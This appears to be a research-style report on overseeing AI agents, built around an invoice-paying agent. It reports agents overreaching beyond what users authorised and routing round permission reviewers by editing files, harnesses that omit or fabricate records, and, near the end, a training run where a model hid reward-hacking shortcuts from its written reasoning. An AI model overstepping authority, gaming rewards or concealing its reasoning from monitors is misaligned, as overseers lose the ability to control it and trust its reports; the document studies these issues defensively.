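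Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of this gap. In a separate exercise, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more context. The announcement has no new figure for wrongly blocked actions, so the latest is still the 0.4% from March.

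Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much less favourable result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They tested auto mode in April with AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 prompts for IT operations work in which the user's aim is clear but the exact target, the extent of the change or the risk is not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised. One reason was that 36.8% of all the actions were edits to project files, which bypass the reviewer. When the agent couldn't find the expected command for a clean-up, it often edited the underlying files and got the same effect. Even among the 160 actions that did reach it, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

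| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, staff use, March | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, planted commands, August | 11% | no figure |
| Anthropic with Apollo Research, synthetic attacks | 7% | no figure |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the reviewer saw, April | 70.3% | 31.9% |

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to the different workload. Anthropic has also changed the reviewer since April. The difference still matters when a company chooses which rate to plan with. Of the clerk's 400 daily requests, 4 are bad. At Anthropic's March rates, a reviewer would miss a bad request on most days and wrongly block one or two good ones. At the AmPermBench rates, it would miss about 3 of the 4 and block 126 good ones. An instruction such as "pay what we owe Larsen" is closer to those in AmPermBench than to a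 plainly dangerous command, because it doesn't specify whether to include the invoice that Larsen and the company are disputing.

Reviewers can also fail because the request doesn't contain the information they need. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which removes temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another, depending on a file the command reads. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks with this kind of hidden harm and paired each with a harmless task that had the same request and command. When they ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks.

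Their own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, gives a reviewer a short report of what changed, and then keeps or reverses the result. When they replaced auto mode's reviewer with Caper, using the same models, harm fell to 6.9%. The reports also prevented unnecessary refusals, as Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins with them and 61.8% without them. Wu and colleagues did not test Caper against attackers who know about it and might, for example, make their code behave well in the trial run.

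Caper's method could work on the steps before a bank transfer, but it wouldn't work on the transfer itself, which can't be tried out and then taken back. The harness could apply a day's batch of payments to a copy of the accounts, and the reviewer would see if a supplier's balance had gone negative, as it would after a duplicate payment.

### User-written rules in a simulated day

Yan ran an experiment on 4 and 5 August 2026 to test whether people's own rules protect them better than repeated approvals do. The 113 participants left after exclusions were all US residents who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised the same scripted assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the assistant might book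 the airport ride the user wanted and then also buy a $25 lounge pass.

One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automated reviewer that allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically. Yan checked the category of every action by hand, so the mapper's errors did not affect the results.

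| Group | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Automated review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| User-written rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules cut prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 but did not reliably save time, because participants had to write them.

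The rules protected people poorly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left them to approve or reject each of those actions themselves. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every private-data action in the script was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked only overreach there, but 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask". They couldn't know that every such action would be overreach when they wrote the rule, and keeping the decision open may have seemed sensible.

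Participants with their own rules approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve every action. Selection could explain part of this gap, since people who chose "never" no longer saw those prompts. It can't explain why the group with rules stopped less overreach in total, because that total includes the 31 actions blocked by "never" rules. The experiment doesn't show why people approved more. Participants felt equally in control in all three groups, so staff satisfaction isn't a reliable way for a company to judge whether its rules work.

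Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after the random assignment had ended, although the original 94 participants gave a similar result. More importantly, the automated reviewer sent all seven overreach actions to the participant, so the experiment can't show what happens when a reviewer misses one.

Yan also counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, even if the participant welcomed it. Of the participants who saw a request to phone the airport and confirm the flight, about 90% approved it, and many may simply have liked the idea. An accounts department has less freedom to approve actions on that basis. A clerk may think it helpful for the agent to pay an invoice early, even if company policy doesn't provide for it.

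Like these participants, accounts staff have no software background, and they might well also choose "ask" when a broad category mixes good and bad cases. But they know invoices, are responsible for real money, and would see the same types of request for months instead of eleven minutes. An administrator would usually write their rules, working from an existing payment policy with limits and named exceptions. The 20.1-point gap therefore doesn't predict what a company would see. The experiment does give companies a reason to count their own "ask" rules and check how staff respond to the resulting prompts.

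### Whether human approval can scale

Security specialists disagree about how much to rely on human approval. Sarginson (2026) argues in *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* that securing agents requires verifiable authorisation by a person. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports the opposing view that companies will soon run thousands of agents and can't always depend on human approval.

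The volume of requests supports the second view if people have to approve each action. A thousand agents, each as busy as the invoice agent, would produce 400,000 requests a day. Volunteers in the Consent Ledger experiment took 16.3 seconds with a plain prompt. At that rate, 400,000 requests would occupy about 226 people for eight hours. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with its automated reviewer than with manual approval. A similar reduction would leave 2,000 requests, or about nine hours of work. OpenAI's figure comes from coding inside a sandbox, where most actions need no approval, so a payment system might not come close to the same reduction.

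Adding staff wouldn't solve the problem either. Anthropic's testers missed more than 86% of the dangerous commands, and Yan's participants approved two in five overreach actions even when they had to decide on every action. A person's approval shows who made the decision, which matters for accountability, but it is weak evidence that the person would have noticed a problem.

This doesn't mean companies can leave consequential actions to an automated reviewer. AmPermBench shows that a reviewer can perform badly when instructions are vague, and Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Reviewers also typically go wrong in judging what a person has consented to. The person who gave the instruction can settle in a few seconds whether "pay what we owe Larsen" covers the disputed invoice, while a model can only infer it.

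Sarginson is therefore more convincing about who holds authority than about the need for more prompts. People can authorise an action in advance by writing a rule that settles whether it is allowed. Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule, such as one for a single recipient, for the user to confirm. To guard against fatigue, someone other than the clerk who gave those approvals should probably confirm the rule.

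For the invoice agent, the finance director could deny payments to accounts that nobody has verified by phone and allow exact matches under €500. Changes to bank details and emails to the auditor would always go to a clerk, and an automated reviewer would judge the rest. The clerk would then see far fewer but harder requests. Neither Yan's participants nor Anthropic's testers worked with a queue like that, so the company would have to measure the clerk's catch rate itself, for instance by planting errors.

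## What an agent's audit trail must record

An approval gate or a standing rule determines whether a payment may go ahead. Months later, someone may need to check whether that control worked. Suppose a furniture supplier complains in June that it never received payment for its March invoice. The finance director needs to know which account the agent paid, where it got the account number and who approved the payment.

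### Debugging logs and audit trails

The company probably has logs already, but engineers keep them mainly to find out why software is slow or broken. An entry might show that the payment tool ran for 340 milliseconds without an error but omit the amount, which may be what is in dispute. Engineers also often keep only a sample of runs to save space, so the logs may not include the disputed payment at all.

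*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record (one where later changes can be detected) that links technical facts with people's decisions. In its hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate months later, the bank needs to know which model version and prompt template were live and who had approved them. In many companies, investigators would have to search configuration files, deployment logs and email threads to find this out.

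*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the actions an agent takes while it runs. The paper calls a system auditable if it preserves enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to determine whether the system complied with policy and who was responsible. A monitoring dashboard can display every prompt and tool name and still fail this test if it leaves out approvals or if anyone with database access can edit the entries.

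### The five conditions

Nian and colleagues derive five conditions from what an auditor must establish: whether a particular action, in its context, complied with policy, which person or component was responsible, and that the evidence is sound.

**Action recoverability** means that an auditor can reconstruct each action that matters to a policy from the record. The paper measures it by coverage, the share of those actions that appear in the record, and fidelity, the average share of necessary fields preserved for each recorded action. If the invoice agent makes 400 payments and the log records each one with only two of the eight fields an auditor needs, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 25%.

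**Lifecycle coverage** means recording the rest of the run, including retries, approvals and handovers between agents. Suppose the agent tried to pay an unverified account, a rule blocked it, and it then paid the same invoice through a different account. A log containing only the successful payment would make the run look routine. Nian and colleagues measure both the share of phases recorded and how much is missing, because a record that covers 90% of phases may lack one step or a thousand. If no approval phase appears, the auditor can't tell whether the approval never happened or the software failed to log it. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might resolve this, but the paper leaves the problem open.

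**Policy checkability** means a program can determine from the record whether the agent complied with a policy. The result is "comply", "violate" or "undecidable". This works only for structural policies, such as a rule that a certain tool requires prior approval. A rule such as "Don't disclose anything that could identify a customer" depends on meaning, and the paper offers no method for checking it automatically.

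To attribute responsibility, an audit trail must record the full chain from the tool that acted back to the person who started the work. Naming only the last agent in the chain is not enough.

**Evidence integrity** means that nobody can alter the record unnoticed. One way to achieve this is to link each entry cryptographically to the one before. The other four conditions depend on evidence integrity, since an auditor can't rely on an approval that someone could have added afterwards.

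Nian and colleagues don't formally prove that these five conditions are enough, and they don't say what level of coverage or fidelity a company should accept. The conditions are still a useful checklist, because a log can fail any one of them while meeting the rest.

### One payment, field by field

For the disputed furniture invoice, a sufficient record might look like this:

| Field | Example entry | Use in a dispute |
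|---|---|---|
| Request | "Pay this week's furniture invoices", from the accounts manager | Gives the task and the person who set it |
| Arguments | Payment tool, €4,180, account ending in 2291, invoice 2093 | Fixes exactly what the agent proposed |
| Result | Bank accepted the payment, reference 60417 | Separates money sent from money proposed |
| Data origin | Amount from the emailed invoice, account number from the supplier database | Traces a wrong account number to its source |
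| Model and prompt version | Model release, system prompt 14, harness 3.2 | Finds other payments by the same set-up |
| Policy decision | Held for approval under rule 6, policy version 9 | Identifies the rule in force that day |
| Approver | Clerk 27 approved these arguments at 10:41:02 | Shows who accepted the payment, and when |
| Time | Proposed 09:14:30, sent 10:41:03 | Puts the events in order |

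Like the Consent Ledger's monitor, the harness should write these entries from the calls it carries out, not from the model's account. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a similar sample entry for a single tool call, which also records how many times the agent has changed its plan since the user approved it. This count is useful because the user may not have approved the version of the plan the agent was following when it made the call.

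The approver field is stronger if the approval is tied to a single payment. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol does this. The user signs a mandate that contains a hash of the transaction (a short code computed from its contents), so a mandate for €4,180 won't match a payment of €4,810.

### Why one missing field makes a policy undecidable

The company's policy is that these payments need prior approval. If the records had no approver field, which includes the time of approval, an auditor could not tell from them whether the agent followed that policy last year.

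That year could have gone two ways, each with 100,000 payments. In one, a clerk approved every payment before it went out. In the other, a software update broke the approval gate in March, and the harness released held payments without waiting for approval. The agent made the same payments at the same times in both. Without an approver field, the two logs are identical, so no analysis of the log can show which version happened, however many entries of the same kind are added.

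Nian and colleagues state this as a general rule. If even one field that a policy requires is missing from the record of every step that could bear on the policy, the result is "undecidable". They concede that this is "not a deep result", but it means that a company should list its policies and work out which fields each one needs before it starts recording, since it can't add missing fields to last year's records.

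The audit trail must record who approved each payment and when. A log that shows a payment "held for approval" and then sent doesn't prove that anyone approved it, because the gate may have failed, and the audit is supposed to check whether it worked. Without a time, an auditor can't tell whether the clerk approved the payment before or after it left. Under the rules suggested earlier for the invoice agent, exact matches below €500 need no approval. For these, the harness should record "not required" and the rule that made it so, because a blank field could also mean that nobody gave approval or that logging failed.

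### Recovering what the log left out

Other evidence can sometimes make up for a missing record. If a clerk approved a payment by email, for example, the email may survive. But if the approval left no trace anywhere, later analysis can't recreate it.

Nian and colleagues report more success in identifying which agent wrote what. Their technique, implicit execution tracing, slightly alters each agent's word choices as it generates text, in a pattern that an auditor with the right key can detect. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (the word fragments that models produce) to the correct agent. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, agent-level attribution was only 22% to 24%, which is a weak basis for assigning blame, though other methods reached at most about 4%. The technique also has to be in place before the agents generate the text, and it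 can't recover a missing record of human approval.

The cause of a failure can be hard to find even when logs exist. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems, on which the best of three initial methods identified the responsible step in 14.2% of cases. Newer methods may do better, but the paper also notes that the traces omit key fields.

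### Identities and delegated credentials

If an agent logs in with a clerk's credentials, a record that names "clerk 27" doesn't reliably show that the clerk acted. *AI Identity* (2026) traces the problem to OAuth 2.0, a common standard for letting one program act for a user in another. Because agents often act long after the user has left and call several services in one task, developers who use OAuth unmodified end up letting the agent reuse the user's token or giving it a broad, permanent key.

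A delegated credential identifies both the agent and the person it acts for. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) also describes designs in which an intermediary holds the real credential, checks the agent's permission and performs the operation, so the agent has no reusable password to leak.

Keeping the chain intact is harder when agents hand work to one another. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built a broker to do this, a program outside the models that issues and checks credentials. It lets a handover reduce authority but never increase it. In the invoice example, the finance director might authorise the invoice agent to pay known suppliers up to €5,000 each until six o'clock. When the invoice agent passes the furniture payment to a separate payment agent, the broker exchanges its credential for one that permits only €4,180 to the account ending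 in 2291, works only for the payment agent and soon expires. When the payment agent calls the bank tool, the broker checks the credential and logs the whole chain from the finance director to the tool.

The broker rejected all 200,000 forged credentials in a test and took about 2.6 microseconds per decision. Its one acknowledged weakness is that an attacker who can impersonate the payment agent can use that agent's stolen credential. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles, and they tested a small prototype in an artificial environment. They also found that none of three popular frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) records a delegation chain by default. The Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules cover some of Dantuluri and Sundi's requirements, but not delegation chains between agents.

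*AIP* (2026) proposes signed credentials that add 340 to 380 bytes per handover, so five handovers would take less than two kilobytes. The obstacle is the lack of an agreed format rather than size, since *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain of handovers trace the chain back to the original person.

A handover can also drop the limits on an approval. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) lists what a handover must preserve, including which items a person approved, under what conditions, and whether they later changed the decision. If a clerk approves three of five payments and then withdraws one, a payment agent that receives only "batch approved" will send all five.

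### Why a trace does not show authority

Engineers often follow an agent's work with a trace, which links each operation to the one that caused it. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that these links can't generally show which person's authority an action fell under.

Each entry in an agent's audit trail must identify the delegation it belongs to. For example, two clerks might use the invoice agent on the same afternoon. One asks it to pay invoices, which requires the raw invoice rows. The other asks for the auditor's monthly totals and has no permission to use those rows. The log shows the agent reading the rows, calculating totals and sending an email. If the entries don't identify the delegation, a year-end auditor can't tell whether the agent read the rows for the payments, which was allowed, or for the email, which was not.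 The record in the approval example also lacked the one field needed to tell two possible histories apart.

A session number doesn't solve this, because one delegation may produce several sessions when the agent retries, and a second agent in another system will have its own session. Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway that attaches a delegation identifier to each tool call as it runs and records which delegations led to others. They work at Splunk, part of Cisco, which sells log-analysis software, but their proof doesn't depend on any product. The identifier can't establish intent, though. If hostile text in an invoice caused a payment, the record would still correctly place that payment under the clerk's delegation.

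### Shared formats and current software

An accounts department may use an agent from one vendor, a payment system from another and a log store from a third. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for their records. Its traces consist of spans, each a timed entry for one operation with a link to its parent span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* standardises names for operations such as invoking an agent, and for details such as the agent's version, the model and the number of tokens. The agent spans have no standard field for an approver or a policy decision, and message contents are optional, so a compliant trace could omit most of the payment record above. A company can add its own fields, but other vendors' software won't be able to interpret them.

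The format is also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the conventions moved to their own repository in June and still had no official release on 21 August. Vendors are adopting them anyway. Anthropic began a public beta of trace export in October, according to *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026). Claude Code places a sub-agent's spans under the parent's tool call, so the handover appears in a single trace. That helps an auditor see what caused what, though Mishra and Sharad's argument about authority still applies. Connecting other frameworks can be laborious, and OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes an attempt to have agents do much of the work.

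Nian and colleagues used an automated tool to scan six open-source agent projects for security weaknesses. The tool reported 617 findings, of which 269 were rated critical and 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The researchers argue that software with such gaps is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This evidence is indirect because the scan did not test whether anyone could audit the projects. Only 134 findings were in the highest confidence tier, and when the researchers ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, automated sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms. The original 617 findings are therefore better treated as places to check than as confirmed flaws.

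### Time and storage

Checking each tool call and signing a record of it takes little time. Nian and colleagues measured Aegis, a program that inspects every tool call before it runs, applies the company's rules and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and at most 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of them. At the median, 10,000 calls a day would add 83 seconds. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had selected and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, but it captured only part of the chain of responsibility. The same research group developed Aegis, the scanner and the tracing technique, and has not yet tried all five conditions together on one working system.

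Saving full prompts can take a lot of storage, because the harness resends the whole history to the model at every call. If each of 60 calls adds 1,500 words, saving the full prompt every time would store about 2.7 million words, while saving each new part once would store 90,000. If the harness compresses the history, it should save the summary too, because the model works from that summary afterwards.

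### Personal data, trade secrets and retention

The details that settle a dispute are often the ones a company least wants to copy. Invoices contain sole traders' names and bank details, and an agent's prompts may contain negotiated prices. OpenTelemetry warns that message histories are likely to include personal data. Turning off message content doesn't remove all the personal data. Logs exported from Cowork, Anthropic's product for office tasks, include users' email addresses whatever the content setting, and error messages can repeat part of a request.

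Mistral's *Data redaction* describes software that finds known patterns in a trace and removes them before the trace leaves the customer's machine, and calls this redaction "a safety net, not a guarantee". Pattern matching can find a bank account number, but it will probably miss a sentence in which a supplier asks for early payment because the owner is ill.

Redaction can also destroy evidence. If the software removes the account number from the payment record, an auditor can no longer check that the money went to a verified account, so that policy becomes undecidable too. One compromise is to replace the number with a code computed from it using a secret key, which lets the auditor test whether two numbers match without seeing either. Nian and colleagues list similar techniques but acknowledge that they have not established which preserve enough detail for an audit.

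Companies can also control where the full text goes. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* explains how to send complete records from its Microsoft Office add-ins to a system the customer runs, where the customer controls encryption and retention. OpenClaw advises users to capture content only if they have approved a retention policy for it. Even then, it leaves out system prompts, so a user who needs the prompt version for an audit would have to record it separately.

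Deciding how long to keep these records is difficult. A supplier may dispute a payment a year later, and some laws set minimum periods for keeping records, but data-protection rules such as the EU's GDPR push companies to keep less. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests limiting retention or keeping only a summary of where data came from. The accounts department could keep the eight fields for several years, in a store that few people can read, and delete full prompts and email text after 90 days. In June, the department could still establish that clerk 27 approved €4,180 to the account ending in 2291 and that the account number came from the supplier database, but it could no longer reread the March email to check whether the supplier had asked for a different account.

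## Whether an outsider can rely on the record

In the June dispute, the company can produce its entry for clerk 27's approval. The furniture supplier has little reason to accept it, because the company's own harness wrote the entry and the company has stored it ever since. The company can use cryptography to show that nobody has changed the entry since March, but not that it was true when the harness wrote it.

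### Hash chains and signatures

Changing even one character of a text gives it an unrelated hash, the short code that software computes from it. In a hash chain, software calculates each entry's code from its text and the code of the entry before it. The furniture payment might produce these three entries (real codes are much longer):

| Entry | Text | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
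| 1 | Agent proposed €4,180 to account 2291 | none | a7f1 |
| 2 | Clerk 27 approved | a7f1 | 3c90 |
| 3 | Bank accepted payment, reference 60417 | 3c90 | e25b |

If someone later changes "clerk 27" to "clerk 31", entry 2 gives a different code, perhaps 91d4, which doesn't match the stored 3c90. If they replace the stored code as well, entry 3's code no longer matches, because it depends on 3c90. They would have to recalculate every code from there to the end of the log.

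Anyone who controls the whole file can do that in moments. The chain therefore constrains the company only if someone outside it, such as an auditor, holds a copy of e25b. With that copy, the auditor could also tell if entry 3 were missing, which the remaining entries wouldn't show because 1 and 2 form a valid chain on their own.

The company digitally signs e25b with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Someone who can edit the file but doesn't have the private key can't sign an altered chain, but the company can.

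*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids this problem by publishing codes where the company can't change them. Its prototype combines the codes of, say, 100 entries in a Merkle tree and puts a single 32-byte result on a public blockchain. An auditor can verify one payment using about seven codes from the tree, without seeing the other 99 entries. In tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering. Publishing cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries, so a company with 400 payments a day and three entries for each would pay about $10 a year.

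An entry can pass every check and still be false. If the approval gate fails and the harness writes "clerk 27 approved" anyway, it calculates the code from the false text, so every later check succeeds. If the harness never records an event, the chain shows no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't guarantee the truth of entries written after an attacker takes over the machine, and they explicitly exclude completeness from its goals. The hash-chained design in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* assumes that nobody has compromised the harness and that the operator won't rewrite the store.

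### False and incomplete records

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the harness itself is unreliable. The researchers added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, an open-source coding agent, then made aider record the model's output incorrectly. The chain still verified in all 28 runs, including 14 in which aider left out the model's reply and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never produced.

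The researchers also audited sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, for a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. None of them keeps one; three have only an append-only log written by the same software, and the other thirteen have nothing of the kind. A language model read the source code and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from a second vendor also found no such record, but the human checkers did not review this part of the audit. The audit left out Claude Code, whose source is not public. A company could add an outside record to any of the sixteen frameworks.

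Records can also lose content by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. When Dai and colleagues ran it as released, the records of 19 of 28 runs lacked tool calls the model had made. Everything in those records was true, but they gave no sign that anything was missing. An invoice agent with the same flaw might propose three payments at once, one of them to an unverified account, and the record would show only the acceptable payment it proposed next.

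The researchers found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, nearly all of them SWE-agent's. They could identify these only because they had kept a second record of each run.

### What readers notice

A careful reader might still spot a problem in the record itself. To test this, Dai and colleagues ran five coding harnesses on fourteen software tasks, for 140 primary runs with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model. They then gave three models the record of each run, the final code changes and the output of a failing test from before the run. Among other things, they asked which bug the agent had worked on. The three models identified it in 74%, 81% and 91% of runs. With only the final code, none identified it in more than 17%, so the records were informative.

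The models were much worse at detecting false records. The researchers copied 115 records and made one change to each copy, such as removing a tool call or turning a failed test into a pass. Readers saw one version at a time and judged whether someone had altered it. The human panel's figures are majority verdicts from three people per record.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
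|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling altered records from sound ones, but where alterations are rare, most of the records it flagged would be sound. If 10 of a company's 1,000 records were altered, it would flag about 5 of them along with about 50 sound ones. Clumsier alterations might be easier to catch, since the researchers had refined theirs until a strong model shown both versions couldn't tell which was altered.

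Omissions were especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. It caught all 14 fabricated sentences. However, when the researchers asked only what had happened in those runs, it quoted the fabricated sentence as the agent's own report every time. An auditor who asks a model to summarise a disputed payment is also asking only what happened.

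The models also overestimated how well the record supported their answers. They had to quote their evidence and label each quotation as corroborated if it rested on something other than the agent's own words, or uncorroborated if it did not. Compared with a mechanical check of who wrote each passage, the models overstated the corroborated share by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points. In the invoice case, a reader might mistakenly treat the agent's message "I checked the account number" as proof of a check, when only the result of the database lookup would support it.

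### A second record outside the harness

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose a second record, or ledger, kept by a separate process that the harness can't alter. Any harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so they place loggers at those two points. One stores every request to the model and every reply, and the other stores every program the agent starts and every file it changes.

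Software then compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. An item found only in the ledger was omitted from the record, while an item found only in the record is either fabricated or a genuine item that the harness rewrote. For example, if the ledger holds a model's request to pay an account ending in 7718 and the record doesn't, the software reports the request as missing, even if the record looks orderly.

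In the strictest test, the researchers fixed every comparison rule before doing 84 new runs with a different vendor's model. The comparison reported 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. The omissions it reported in 15 of the clean records were real tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped.

In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but at first it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. The researchers reduced this to 1 by adding exemptions to the rules, mainly for the last tool output of a run, which never goes back to the model. Because they wrote some of those exemptions after seeing the records, the lower figure is not a fair estimate of the false-alarm rate. A company would probably need to make similar adjustments for its own harness.

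Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and asked it to insert fabrications that would get past them. All 65 attempts with new wording failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded. In a payment log, the same trick could make one real confirmation look like two. A stricter rule, which lets each ledger item account for only one item in the record, stopped all 50 attempts in the next round.

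The ledger has several blind spots:

- It can't verify the prompts the harness writes, because no independent process witnesses where they came from.
- It has only an exit code, a number indicating success or failure, for the last tool output of a run. A harness could change the text of that output without detection.
- It shows that the model wrote a sentence, but not that the sentence is true.
- An operator who controls the ledger can rewrite it.

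The operator problem is easier to solve if the model's vendor keeps its own copies of the model calls. The researchers retrieved the vendor's copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly.

A harness can also pass false results to both the model and the record. In 14 runs, the researchers changed any failing test results to passes before either received them, so the log of model traffic contained the same false results. Eleven of those runs had a failing result to change, and the log of programs revealed the change in all 11 because it held the test's real exit code.

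These experiments covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so a company would have to choose different logging points for payments. The bank's statement provides independent evidence that money left the account. The clerk's approval is harder to confirm, because it passes through neither the model nor the bank. An approval system separate from the harness, with its own log, would provide independent evidence of the approval.

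### Finding the step that caused a failure

Even a complete and accurate record doesn't show which step caused a failure. Researchers call the task of finding that step failure attribution. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the paper's example, one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another overlooks a film in it at step 16, and the wrong total first appears at step 19. The decisive error is the oversight at step 16.

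The early figure of 14.2% for finding the exact faulty step comes from Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by groups of agents. Newer methods do much better. Deng and colleagues use a model to map which steps used information from earlier ones, trace the effects of suspicious steps and choose the decisive one. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works backwards through handovers and repeated details, such as numbers, so that the model reads fewer irrelevant steps. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple statistical ranker instead of a language model, trained on labelled failures to pick out the faulty step from its wording.

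| Benchmark | Failures | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Natural | Deng and colleagues | 52.7% |
| Who&When | Natural | Luo and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46.2% |
| LongRCA | Long runs, 156 steps on average | Luo and colleagues | 23.6% |
| Who&When Pro | Deliberately injected | Duan and colleagues | 90.9% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | Duan and colleagues | 27.1% |

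The 90.9% is probably a poor guide to real failures. Researchers create the injected failures by instructing an agent to make an error at a chosen step, and this can leave telltale wording. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that looked at each step's written reasoning in isolation. It still found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps in two of the benchmark's agent systems. On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7% of injected errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. Xu and Gao did not test Duan and colleagues' ranker, but it also relies on wording, and its accuracy also drops on natural failures.

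For natural failures, current methods find the exact step about half the time on Who&When and about a quarter of the time on harder sets. Counting near misses makes the results look better than they are. Deng and colleagues' method comes within three steps of the error in 71.7% of Who&When cases, but about two-thirds of those runs average fewer than nine steps, so a seven-step window covers most of the run. Luo and colleagues gave their model the correct answer to each Who&When task, which an investigator may not have. They did not rerun the tasks to check whether correcting the steps it identified would lead to success.

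Attribution can still give an engineer somewhere to start, but it is too unreliable to settle who should bear the loss from a bad payment. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduced TraceElephant, reports that accuracy in finding the faulty step fell from 28% to 16% when the record held each step's output but not its input. If the invoice agent paid the wrong account, an investigator needs the model's input to tell whether the database returned the wrong number or the model miscopied the right one.

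### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and some harnesses store it. For the furniture payment, the stored reasoning might include "The account number matches the supplier database, so the payment can go ahead." A model's written reasoning can leave out what led to its action, so this sentence may not explain why the model made the payment.

Developers often train a model by rewarding successful answers, and the model may learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. A model can avoid that kind of penalty by giving up the shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

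According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the change.

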